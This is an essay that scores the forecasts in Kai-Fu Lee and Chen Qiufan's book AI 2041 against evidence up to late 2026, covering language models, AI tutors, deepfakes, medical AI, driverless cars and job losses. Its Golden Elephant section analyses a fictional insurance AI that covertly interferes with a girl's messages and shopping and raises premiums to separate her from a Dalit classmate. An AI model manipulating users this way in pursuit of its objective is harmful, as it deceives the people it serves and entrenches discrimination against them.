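# AI 2041: Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan's ten scenarios of life with AI, and how they compare with events so far

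## What is AI 2041, and how were its forecasts made?

*AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future* is a 2021 book about ordinary life with artificial intelligence (AI) twenty years on. Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science fiction writer, wrote ten short stories for it, and Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, followed each one with an essay on the technology in it. Lee and Chen write that the stories rest on technologies that, by Lee's estimate, have a better than 80 percent chance of arriving by 2041. The book can therefore be read as a forecast as well as fiction.

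Lee earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, held senior jobs at Apple and Microsoft, ran Google's business in China and then founded the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. His 2018 book *AI Superpowers* argued that the United States led in AI research while China was quicker to put AI to use. After *AI 2041* came out, he founded an AI company, 01.AI, which he still heads. Chen, born in 1981, spent more than ten years in technology companies, including Google, before becoming a full-time writer. He is best known for the novel *Waste Tide*, and he calls his approach "science fiction realism".

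Lee and Chen had already combined AI and fiction before *AI 2041*. In 2019 Chen's story "State of Trance", written partly by a model trained on his prose, won a competition run by a Shanghai literary magazine, ahead of an entry by the Nobel laureate Mo Yan. In *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, Hernandez credits Lee with developing the model and adds that one of the judges was an AI.

Currency, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published the English edition in September 2021. Chen wrote the stories in Chinese, and the bibliographic site Author Wars lists the translators as Andy Dudak, Emily Jin, Blake Stone-Banks and Benjamin Zhou. An edition in traditional Chinese characters has a title that means roughly "foreseeing ten new worlds of the future". A US paperback followed on 5 March 2024, with a new foreword by Lee, according to Penguin Random House. Lee wrote the foreword in the summer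 of 2023, some months after ChatGPT had become a mass product, so it shouldn't count when scoring the book's forecasts.

### Scientific fiction

Each chapter opens with a short note from Lee, followed by Chen's story and then Lee's longer analysis. Lee began by drawing up what he calls a "technology map", on which he estimated when each technology would mature, how long it would take to gather data and refine the AI, and how easily a company could turn it into a product in a given industry. He also included obstacles, such as regulation, and conflicts that might suit a plot. Chen then invented the people and places. He and Lee's team also read recent research papers, talked to specialists and visited AI companies.

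Lee calls the result "scientific fiction". Its stories may use only technology that already exists or that one can reasonably expect to mature within twenty years. He says he avoided guessing at fundamental breakthroughs and mostly extrapolated from existing methods. He estimated that AI had penetrated less than 10 percent of industries, so the spread of known techniques would change a great deal even without new inventions. This approach is rather bold about adoption but leaves little room for unexpected research advances. In the 2023 foreword, Lee admitted that even he had not known how explosive the next wave would be.

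Most of the AI in the book runs on deep learning, which means training many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. The objective function is the quantity that training makes as high or as low as possible, such as the number of photographs a system labels correctly. A large language model learns to predict text and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the leading example when Lee wrote.

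Lee did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, by 2041. His reason, quoted on the review site Mal Warwick on Books, was that researchers had made little progress on modelling things such as creativity, reasoning and emotions. Leaving AGI out follows from the rule against breakthroughs. It also affects the rest of the book, because Lee assumed that people would keep an advantage over machines in those areas.

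Chen set the stories in different parts of the world, and *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041* describes this variety as one of the book's deliberate strengths.

| Story | Setting | Plot | Technology or issue in Lee's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Elephant | Mumbai | An insurer's AI interferes with a schoolgirl's romance | Deep learning, big data |
| Gods Behind the Masks | Lagos | A young video maker takes a job forging a deepfake (a convincing synthetic video of a real person) | Computer vision, deepfakes, biometrics |
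| Twin Sparrows | Seoul | Orphaned twins with AI tutors grow into rivals | Language processing, GPT-3, AGI |
| Contactless Love | Shanghai | A woman isolated by a long pandemic tries to hold on to a romance | AI in healthcare, robots |
| My Haunting Idol | Tokyo | A fan summons the "ghost" of a pop star to help solve his murder | Virtual reality, brain-computer interfaces |
| The Holy Driver | Colombo | A young Sri Lankan drives distant cars by remote control and foils an attack | Autonomous vehicles, smart cities |
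| Quantum Genocide | Keflavik, Iceland | A scientist turns quantum computing and drone swarms to revenge | Quantum computers, Bitcoin security, autonomous weapons |
| The Job Savior | San Francisco | A company finds occupations for displaced workers after a basic income has failed | Job displacement, basic income |
| Isle of Happiness | Artificial island, Qatar | A magnate tries to engineer happiness for chosen guests | Personal data, privacy |
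| Dreaming of Plenitude | Brisbane | A caregiver looks after an environmental scientist with early Alzheimer's disease | Post-scarcity economics, the future of money |

The stories are ordered roughly from basic to advanced technology, and the later ones turn more towards politics and economics. Lee says the final four show different pathways the world might take, so he is not predicting that all four will come true together in 2041.

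### How "The Golden Elephant" works

The opening chapter shows most clearly how story and essay fit together. *The Golden Elephant* (Chen, 2021) follows Nayana, a tenth-grader in Mumbai whose mother, Riya, signs the family up with Ganesh Insurance during a half-price holiday sale. In return, Riya shares the data of everyone in the household. The insurer's apps, branded with a golden elephant, send reminders, discounts and warnings, and the premium rises or falls with the family's behaviour.

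For a while this does a lot of good. Nayana's grandparents take their medicine on time. Her father quits smoking and stops weaving through traffic, and the whole family keeps sweets away from her eight-year-old brother, whose doctor has told him to cut down on sugar. The company also gains, since healthier customers are more profitable.

Nayana had a crush on a new classmate, Sahej, before her mother bought the policy. Hoping for advice about him, she lets the insurer's apps read her social media account, but whenever she looks at his page or shops for a present for him, a notification interrupts her or a page fails to load. By the time she telephones him, the premium has risen by 0.73 rupees. She doesn't understand why until Sahej explains that he is a Dalit, from the group at the bottom of the Hindu caste system whom others used to call untouchable. He says nobody told the AI about caste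 or needed to, because "all it needs is its users' history."

His phrase for the cause is "objective function maximization". Chen leaves some of the steps to the reader, but the mechanism seems to run like this:

1. The company gives its system one goal, the lowest possible premium. If premiums follow risk, that amounts to the lowest predicted cost of claims.
2. The system searches customers' records for anything that goes along with high costs. Illness and poor neighbourhoods do, and after centuries of discrimination both also go along with caste.
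3. Sahej's social media account is nearly empty, which puzzles Nayana. But his family has a Ganesh policy too, so the company holds plenty of data on him anyway.
4. As Nayana gets closer to Sahej, her data start to look more like the data of people with high costs, and her predicted risk goes up.
5. The system can change prices and send messages, and it uses whichever of these brings the prediction down. Keeping the two apart brings it down.
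6. Nayana's happiness and fairness to Sahej appear nowhere in the goal, so they count for nothing.

All of this can happen without anyone at the insurer being prejudiced. In the note before the story, Lee describes the general problem as AI that pursues certain goals single-mindedly and creates "detrimental externalities", the economists' term for harms to people outside a transaction. The pressure is also heavier on the poorer family. Sahej will not go into a restaurant with Nayana because the indulgence would raise the premium on a policy that his sick mother depends on. If enough customers obey the warnings to stay away from his neighbourhood, the old separation will continue, and next year's data will contain the same pattern.

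The fourth step is the weakest. Chen never explains why a teenage friendship should affect anyone's expected claims within days, and 0.73 rupees is an odd sum for a premium that Riya says is "going through the roof". The third step is much stronger. A system can discriminate through substitutes for a characteristic missing from its data, so forbidding the insurer to record caste would not help.

Sahej's remedy is to study AI engineering so that he can help change the system. He would have to change its objective. Suppose the insurer's system minimises predicted claims, *C*. A repaired system might minimise *C* + *λF*, where *F* measures unfair treatment and *λ* sets how much extra cost the company will bear to avoid it. This would be hard to put into practice. To measure unfair treatment of Dalits, the company would have to know which customers are Dalits, and in the story Sahej's school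 hides his surname so that people will not know. Somebody also has to choose *λ*, and the insurer makes more money if it is small.

### The 80 percent list

In a review of the book, *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, Robbins (2021) reported that the introduction lists over 70 AI-enabled innovations, each with a more than 80 percent chance of arriving by 2041. The introduction to the 2024 paperback gives Lee's 80 percent estimate but no such list. The 2022 German edition has no list either, and the only chart in its introduction shows four waves of AI applications that began between 2010 and 2018. The first printing may have included a chart that later editions dropped, or the count may be Robbins's own, so 70 is best treated as a working figure.

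If each of 70 items has an 80 percent chance of arriving, the expected number of arrivals is 70 × 0.8 = 56. Fourteen misses would fit the claim, so five or ten failed predictions in 2041 would not be evidence against it. Since Lee wrote "greater than" 80 percent, 56 is a minimum expectation, and 65 arrivals would also fit.

How far below 56 the total must fall to count against him depends on how strongly the items are correlated. If they were independent, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the expected number) would be √(70 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 3.3, and a total below 49 would be surprising. But they are surely not independent. Robots that clean houses and robots that assemble them both need cheap, dexterous machinery, so they will probably arrive together or be late together. With a correlation of only 0.1 between every pair of items, the standard deviation would be about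 9.4, and even a total of 40 would not be conclusive.

A whole story is also much less likely to come true than any single part of it. If a plot needs five independent technologies, each with an 80 percent chance of being available, the chance of having all five is only about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Lee calls the book "a responsible and likely set of scenarios", which may be a fair description of the individual technologies but overstates the likelihood of the scenes Chen built from them.

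Lee's wording leaves unclear what counts as a technology's arrival. He writes of technologies that will "mature" and, in the next sentence, of technologies "coming to pass". In the German edition, *KI 2041* (2022), the translator Thorsten Schmidt chose words that mean introduction to the market, a far lower standard than everyday use. The rule for scientific fiction also admits technology that already existed in 2021, so some of the 56 required no prediction.

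The wording of particular forecasts shows how much this matters. On 14 September 2021 *Time* magazine ran an excerpt from the book, Lee's *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, with a run of predictions for the next twenty years. He attached no separate probability to any of them, but they are the kind of thing a list like this would hold:

- "AI service robots will do almost all household chores for us." A survey of how people spend their time could test this, once someone decides whose households count. Rich families in Shanghai and the average family worldwide may give opposite answers.
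- AI and automation "will replace most blue-collar work". "Most" can mean more than half, which is a usable threshold. But the share of tasks that machines perform and the share of jobs that disappear are different numbers, and Lee does not choose between them.
- AI will design houses, and robots will put them together from prefabricated modules, "dramatically reducing housing costs". The price of building is measurable. "Dramatically" has no number, and a single AI-designed estate would satisfy the first half of the sentence.
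- 3D printers will make customised goods such as dentures and prosthetics at minimal cost. This is fairly easy to check, and fairly easy to get right, since such printing was already under way in 2021.
- Robots will become self-replicating, self-repairing and even partly self-designing. A factory where robots assemble other robots might qualify, or might not.
- AI will eventually "know us better than we know ourselves". No observation could settle this one.

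Chen says he and Lee set out to challenge the stereotype of the bleak AI future and to imagine one "that we would like to live in". Lee, who reports having managed $3 billion in technology investments, earns his living from the industry whose growth he predicts. These motives don't make the forecasts wrong, but they are reasons to expect errors to lean towards fast adoption and happy outcomes, and to check forecasts of either most closely.

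Nobody appears to have published a systematic grading of the book, so any score has to be based on Lee's own wording and on evidence about the present. At the end of 2026, about a quarter of the twenty years has passed. A technology already in wide use counts as an arrival, but one that is still missing can only be judged on whether it is on course to arrive by 2041.

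## What did the book expect of language models, deepfakes, medicine and driverless cars?

Lee got the direction right on all four subjects. He was least accurate about language models, which by late 2026 could do several things he did not expect any machine to do by 2041.

### AI tutors in "Twin Sparrows"

In one of the book's stories, orphaned twins arrive at a South Korean academy at age three, and each designs an AI friend that will also teach him. Golden Sparrow, who loves to win, makes a superhero called Atoman. Silver Sparrow, who is autistic and gifted at art, takes longer and makes one that resembles an amoeba. Different families then adopt the boys. According to Mind Matters' *What If Your Schooling Meant an AI Telling You What To Do?* (2021), Golden's new parents keep upgrading Atoman to push him harder, and he also gets an AI-generated girl to compete with. He excels at mathematics,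 but his social skills decline. Silver's parents treat the technology as one part of his education, and he learns more empathy than his brother. But he dislikes an online classroom designed for children like him, which he finds "false and fragmented".

Lee was more optimistic about all this than Chen. He expected AI to become children's most effective teacher. It would mark exams, notice what bores each pupil, and keep each child on a topic until they mastered it. Human teachers would stay on as mentors and direct the AI tutor.

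Chatbot tutors are already in use, and researchers have tested them in trials. Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in a well-run class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Bastani, Bastani, Sungur and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without one, but 17 percent worse in an exam they sat without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm but did not raise exam marks.

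Golden Sparrow has a similar problem throughout childhood, because practice scores are easy to raise and are a poor substitute for learning. AI tutors have arrived well before 2041, but Lee's claim that they will be the best teachers has been only partly tested, since a two-week physics trial can't show how ten years with Atoman would affect a child.

### GPT-3 and self-supervised training

Lee built the essay after "Twin Sparrows" around GPT-3. Many earlier language systems learned from examples that people had labelled by hand. GPT-3 learned by self-supervised training, in which the text supplies its own answers:

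1. The training program shows the model a stretch of text and hides the next word.
2. The model gives every possible next word a probability.
3. The program looks up the real next word and computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. A *p* of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a *p* of 0.01 costs about 4.6.
4. The program adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the exercise over hundreds of billions of words.

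The training text doesn't need labels, so almost everything people have ever written down can be used. The model is a transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, which learns how much weight to give each earlier word.

Lee wrote that language models were growing about tenfold a year, and he and Chen imagine a "GPT-23" in 2041 trained on every word ever written and every video. He also predicted that an evolved GPT-3 would become a platform for "tens of thousands of smart developers". In the 2023 foreword, Lee and Chen quote that line as fulfilled, which seems fair because ChatGPT appeared fourteen months after the book and thousands of applications followed. The foreword also compares the chatbot Pi to the companions in "Twin Sparrows".

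The name GPT-23 implies roughly one numbered generation a year. OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026, so the numbering is behind schedule, though the models' abilities are far ahead of it. Larger models only partly explain this progress. Growing tenfold a year for twenty years would multiply a model's size by 10²⁰, which no computer could hold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent gains in capability.

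### Why Lee doubted AGI

Lee found that GPT-3 lacked causal reasoning, abstract thinking, explanation, common sense and intentional creativity, according to a reader's notes on the book (Principus, *Kai-Fu Lee*). That was a reasonable description of GPT-3, but he wrongly expected most of the gaps to last for decades. When he spoke at the Computer History Museum a month after publication, his view was that AI "is not strategic or creative, and it cannot love" (Parsons, 2021, *Twenty Years From Now*).

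Lee thought AGI was very unlikely by 2041. In a passage on Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, he says that the missing abilities would probably take "a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning", and that the field had made only one in over sixty years.

The book's conclusion that AGI is unlikely by 2041 follows if one accepts its numbers, which are a dozen breakthroughs still needed and only one in the past sixty years. If breakthroughs come at random at that average rate, the expected number in twenty years is a third, and the chance of twelve or more is about three in a thousand trillion. But if AGI needed only one more breakthrough, the same rate would give a chance of 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28 percent. Nearly everything depends on the estimate of a dozen and on the assumption that each missing ability needs its own invention. The rate is doubtful too, since far more people and money were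 going into AI in 2021 than in 1961.

Later developments have weakened that assumption. Models have gained considerable reasoning ability, and arguably creativity, from next-word prediction followed by further training on problems with checkable answers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), put the number of problems it had tried at about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on around 9 percent of the problems it tried, which were hard enough to occupy professional mathematicians.

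In the same month, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that a basic logic problem always takes exponential time to solve, and computer scientists had based many other results on it. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. That is hard to call a failure of abstract thinking, or "not creative".

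How well AI can set research strategy is less settled. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose the experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. But in *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, and the best model agreed with the experts' labels only 60 percent of the time. Humans would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time, and random guessing 50 percent. Models now seem able to plan research whose results can be measured, but they still seem to be poor judges of which research is worth doing.

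Lee has conceded much of this. In a talk published by The Economic Club of New York (2024), he said that the idea of AGI emerging from next-word prediction "did seem inconceivable to me". He recalled thinking that "five or six more huge breakthroughs" were needed, about half the number in the book. He also said that chapter 3 had described generative AI and its uses correctly, and that only the speed had surprised him. He is right about the uses but too generous to the essay as a whole, because its claim that a dozen breakthroughs were needed was about the limits of the method as well as the timing.

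In the same talk, Lee described an assistant that would buy his wife's birthday present instead of recommending one, but he doubted that such agents would be powerful in 2024. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents, which can send email and make purchases, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). Lee's caution about 2024 was sensible, though the product still came fifteen years before 2041.

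It is too early to judge Lee's prediction about AGI by 2041, but the odds have moved against it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The verdict will depend partly on how AGI is defined. Lee's 2023 foreword says that AI had not yet achieved AGI, but in the same year he told TIME (2023) that "by some measures, we've already achieved it".

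### Virtual idols and AI companions

The fan in "My Haunting Idol" questions the virtual ghost of a dead pop star, which appears in her own surroundings. Lee told the UN's telecommunications agency, in ITU's *2041 envisioned*, that he expected light augmented-reality glasses within about ten years. According to Principus, he thought contact lenses might be the first such device to win mass acceptance. The glasses are on course, and Meta began selling a pair with a small display in one lens in September 2025. Contact lenses are behind, and Mojo Vision, the best-known company making them, stopped work on its lens in 2023. People already use AI companions without either device. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion, 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November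 2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to try it. Lee told ITU that people might come to prefer bots to spouses or friends within his lifetime, and insisted that "AI will not love you back!" He was right to expect demand for AI companions, which is well ahead of the virtual reality he thought would go with it.

### Deepfakes

In "Gods Behind the Masks", a group in Lagos wants Amaka, a young video maker, to forge a video that will inflame ethnic politics. If he refuses, they will release a fake of him kissing another man, which could put him in prison. He eventually turns them down.

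The forgeries in the story come from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks that improve by competing. Lee calls them the forger and the detective. The forger, or generator, turns random numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*). The detective, or detector, looks at any image *x* and returns *D*(*x*), its estimate of the probability that the image is genuine. Training alternates between them:

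- With the generator held fixed, the program shows the detector a mixture of real and forged images and adjusts it to raise log *D*(*x*) for the real ones and log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) for the forged ones. In other words, it gets better at telling them apart.
- With the detector held fixed, the program adjusts the generator so that *D*(*G*(*z*)) goes up. The detector's calculations reveal which features gave a forgery away, and the generator changes those.

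In theory, the contest ends when forged images follow the same statistical pattern as real ones. The detector can then do no better than give every image a probability of ½ of being real. In practice, training often stalls before that point. The method also creates a problem for companies that sell detection software, because a forger who obtains a detector can train the next generator to fool it.

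Most leading image and video generators since 2022 have used diffusion instead. Developers add random noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it, a little at a time. The network can then produce a new picture from pure noise, without a detective network. The method Lee described soon lost its lead, but his forecast that "everything digital can be forged" didn't depend on it. Forgeries have improved and become easier to make faster than he predicted.

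Lee offered two remedies for deepfakes. The first was for every website to scan for them as computers scan for viruses, though he warned ITU that some would get through. The second was for every camera to register each picture at the moment of capture on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter, and for websites to display this proof of origin. Lee thought the second remedy would eliminate deepfakes, but not by 2041, because every device would have to take part.

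Deepfake detectors have performed badly outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media. Their scores on a standard measure of accuracy were 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Scanning would therefore miss many fakes even if every website adopted it.

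Proof of origin has started sooner than Lee expected, and without a blockchain. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches an ordinary digital signature to each photo from its camera app. But viewers may not see such a record once a file is posted online. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, The Washington Post (2025) posted an AI-generated video that carried a record of its origin. Only YouTube told viewers anything about that origin, in a description they had to open. Lee was probably right that full coverage won't come by 2041. He blamed the slow replacement of cameras, but the platforms look like at least as big an obstacle.

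### Diagnosis and new drugs

In "Contactless Love", Chen Nan has shut herself in her Shanghai flat for years out of fear of COVID. She goes out only when she believes her boyfriend from Brazil is ill in hospital, an emergency he has staged to cure her.

Lee predicted in the essay that diagnostic AI would "exceed all but the best doctors" within twenty years, starting with radiology, pathology and eye disease. General practice would follow "one disease at a time". Eventually, most doctors would routinely approve the machine's diagnosis and concentrate on caring for the patient.

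Diagnostic accuracy is ahead of the book's forecast. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. In the study, a single system handled a broad range of illness, whereas the book expected progress one disease at a time.

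The study doesn't quite establish Lee's claim. "All but the best doctors" includes good specialists, but the physicians in the study were generalists working on cases that hospitals would normally send to specialists. They also didn't examine real patients, and much diagnosis starts with an examination.

Adoption is slower, as radiology shows. In the story, AI has taken over most radiologists' work by 2041. Yet *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, even though radiology had more approved AI tools than any other specialty. Lee partly foresaw the delay. In the talk Parsons reported, he described hospitals worrying about who would be liable for an error and who would pay for the software. The prediction still has fifteen years to come true, but it isn't obviously on course.

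Lee expected AI to help scientists "invent many drugs at much lower costs", including treatments for rare diseases. Principus lists his four steps for designing a drug against a virus or other pathogen: work out the sequence of one of its proteins, find the protein's three-dimensional shape, choose a spot on it to target, then generate candidate molecules and pick the best. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the second step before the book came out.

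Lee's example of the whole process was a drug candidate that Insilico Medicine announced in 2021. Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule, now called rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a twelve-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. The trial was small and designed mainly to check safety. Drug discovery looks on course, but its pace depends more on patients and regulators than on computers, because AI can shorten the search for a molecule much more easily than it can shorten a trial.

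### Driverless cars

Chamal, the young Sri Lankan in "The Holy Driver", thinks he is playing a driving game. After a mission to rescue cars from a tsunami, he sees the same scene on the news and realises the passengers were real. He is a "ghost driver", one of the people who take over driverless cars by remote control when the AI can't handle a situation.

Engineers grade automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where a car can drive itself anywhere and needs no steering wheel. A level 4 car also drives itself, but only in places and conditions its makers have approved. According to Principus, Lee expected experimental deployment of level 5 cars around 2030, with help from specially equipped roads and 6G networks, and thought wider use could follow by 2040. Lee added that autonomous cars would "eventually" prevent 90 percent of traffic deaths.

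Waymo, a Google sister company, runs level 4 driverless taxis in American cities. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week without special roads or 6G. According to Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

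That is close to Lee's 90 percent, but it measures injuries, and Lee's figure was for deaths, which are much rarer. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about three over the distance Waymo covered, and a 90 percent cut would have reduced that to about 0.3. With so few deaths expected, nobody can measure the difference reliably yet.

Lee's figure also covers all traffic, so it depends as much on how much of the driving driverless cars do as on how safe they are. If they prevent a fraction *e* of deaths per mile and cover a share *s* of all miles, total deaths fall by roughly *s* × *e*. Even cars that were 90 percent safer would cut deaths by only 45 percent if they did half the driving. Waymo's entire record covers less than 0.01 percent of the miles Americans drive in a year, and the average American car is over twelve years old,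 so replacing the fleet would take a long time even if every new car drove itself. Deaths may well fall by 90 percent eventually, but that seems unlikely to happen by 2041.

Rare situations are still hard for driverless cars, as Lee and Chen both expected. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported no injuries, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). Driverless city taxis have arrived sooner than Lee's timetable for full autonomy (level 5) required, but level 5 itself is at best on schedule.

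An incident in San Francisco in December 2025 came close to Chen's plot. A power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the stopped cars added to the congestion. Waymo's remote staff answer questions but do not steer, so unlike Chamal, they could not have driven the cars out of the way.

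## What did the book expect of jobs, weapons, quantum computers and abundance?

In "The Holy Driver", Chamal has work because the driving AI still needs human help. Later chapters deal with workers whom employers no longer need, new weapons, code-breaking quantum computers, and an economy in which most things cost almost nothing. Lee foresaw the direction of much of this, but he has since abandoned part of his account of which skills would remain human.

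### Jobs in "The Job Savior"

In the story, the pandemic pushes American companies to automate, and mass lay-offs follow. The government introduces a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. People can pay their bills but have nothing to do, and depression, addiction and crime rise. By 2032 the government has repealed the basic income. Companies then form to find new occupations for the unemployed. One of them, Synchia, retrains people whom a construction firm is about to lay off. Its rival OmegaAlliance promises them all jobs in virtual reality, but a Synchia trainee discovers that the virtual tasks are pointless. According to a blogger's summary of the book, the two companies eventually become partners.

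Lee had held this view of basic income for years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview about his previous book, he argued that people get meaning as well as money from a job, so payments alone would leave many depressed. But NAB Amplify reports that he wanted to combine some form of basic income with training and "help finding a new beginning".

The best American trial so far gives little support to the story's version. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues (2024) studied 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group, which is far from social collapse. But most participants could still find jobs, unlike Chen's characters.

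Lee expected AI to struggle with three things even in 2041: creativity, empathy and dexterity. For work that isn't mainly physical, Lee and Chen (2021) sort jobs by how creative and how social they are:

| | Routine work | Creative work |
|---|---|---|
| **Asocial** | AI takes over entirely (telemarketers, insurance adjusters) | AI tools make people more productive (drug researchers) |
| **Social** | People and AI share the job (AI marks and drills, teachers mentor) | People do best (executives who set strategy) |

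Lee evidently uses "asocial" to mean work that needs little warmth, since he includes telemarketers, who talk to people all day. He expected robots to replace warehouse pickers long before 2041, and many builders too, as factories took over making building parts. He expected jobs that need skilled hands in unfamiliar places to last longer.

His remedy is the "3Rs". *Relearn* means warning people in threatened jobs early and training them for work that AI can't do, such as nursing or aircraft repair. *Recalibrate* means redesigning existing jobs around AI, as Lee expected for doctors. *Renaissance* is the hope that people with more free time will turn to art, science and caring for others. The name refers to the Italian Renaissance, when rich cities paid for painters and sculptors. Lee admits that all this would take an "astronomical" amount of money.

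Parsons reports that in October 2021 Lee predicted that job displacement would peak in 5 to 15 years (2026 to 2036) and that unemployment would level off after 20 to 25 (2041 to 2046). Many more interesting new jobs would take 30 to 40 years to appear. On this timetable, the book is set when unemployment is at about its worst, and in late 2026 the period for the peak in displacement has only just begun.

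American office work has already shrunk. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies not hiring people, rather than from lay-offs. That fits Lee's expectation that entry-level work would go first.

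It is disputed how much of this decline AI caused. The report offers AI only as a possible cause, and higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic are also plausible. Few employers can have reorganised much around ChatGPT by April 2023, when it was less than five months old, so AI probably explains more of the later decline than of its start.

Employment in customer service, which Lee also listed as exposed, is declining slowly. Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), put worldwide call centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries as chatbots spread. Yet contact centres and similar firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their trade association (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*,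 November 2026). The worldwide loss is about 2 percent a year. At that rate, call centres would still have around two-thirds of their peak workforce in 2041, so the decline would have to speed up a lot for Lee to be right.

### Lee's changing numbers

Lee has given several figures for job losses, and they don't all measure the same thing. In 2017 he said AI would "probably replace 50% of human jobs". In the IEEE Spectrum interview, he said about half of jobs were "in danger" but left open whether they would go in 15, 20 or 30 years. According to AI and Faith's review of his book *AI Superpowers*, he estimated that machines could do close to half of jobs in the United States within 10 to 20 years, but that fewer would actually disappear. The 40 percent figure comes from a 2019 television interview in which, Futurism reported, Lee said AI would displace 40 percent of the world's workers within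 15 years, or by 2034. The published excerpt from the jobs essay in *AI 2041* gives no percentage, so the 40 percent figure is best treated as Lee's forecast and not the book's.

In May 2024, Lee called his forecast that AI would displace half of all jobs by 2027 "uncannily accurate" (Fortune, 2024). With a year to go, employment figures show no displacement close to that scale.

He has since raised his other estimate too. On 2 December 2026 he said that 40 percent "would be a very conservative estimate", because language models and agents had improved faster than he predicted. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, compared this with McKinsey's forecast of about 36 million displaced jobs and about 41 million new ones in the United States by 2035. The displaced jobs are a little over a fifth of current American employment, or half of Lee's old figure.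 McKinsey also expects new jobs to keep pace with losses, whereas Lee expected them to lag for decades. But it found that only about one in seven displaced workers would have a smooth path to a new job, which is close to what Lee feared.

The bigger change is in which work he considers safe. In 2021 Lee said that people would contribute "creativity, strategy, and passion", and his and Chen's summary for the Next Big Idea Club listed strategic thinking and analysis among the things AI could not do. In December 2026 he named analytical work, brainstorming and strategy as the work most at risk. This undermines the first of the 3Rs. In the 2021 essay, Lee told governments to train displaced workers in strategy, creativity, empathy and dexterity, and anyone who took the advice about strategy would now be in one of the most exposed groups. Lee had foreseen that some people would retrain and then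 lose the new job too, but he didn't expect this to happen to strategists.

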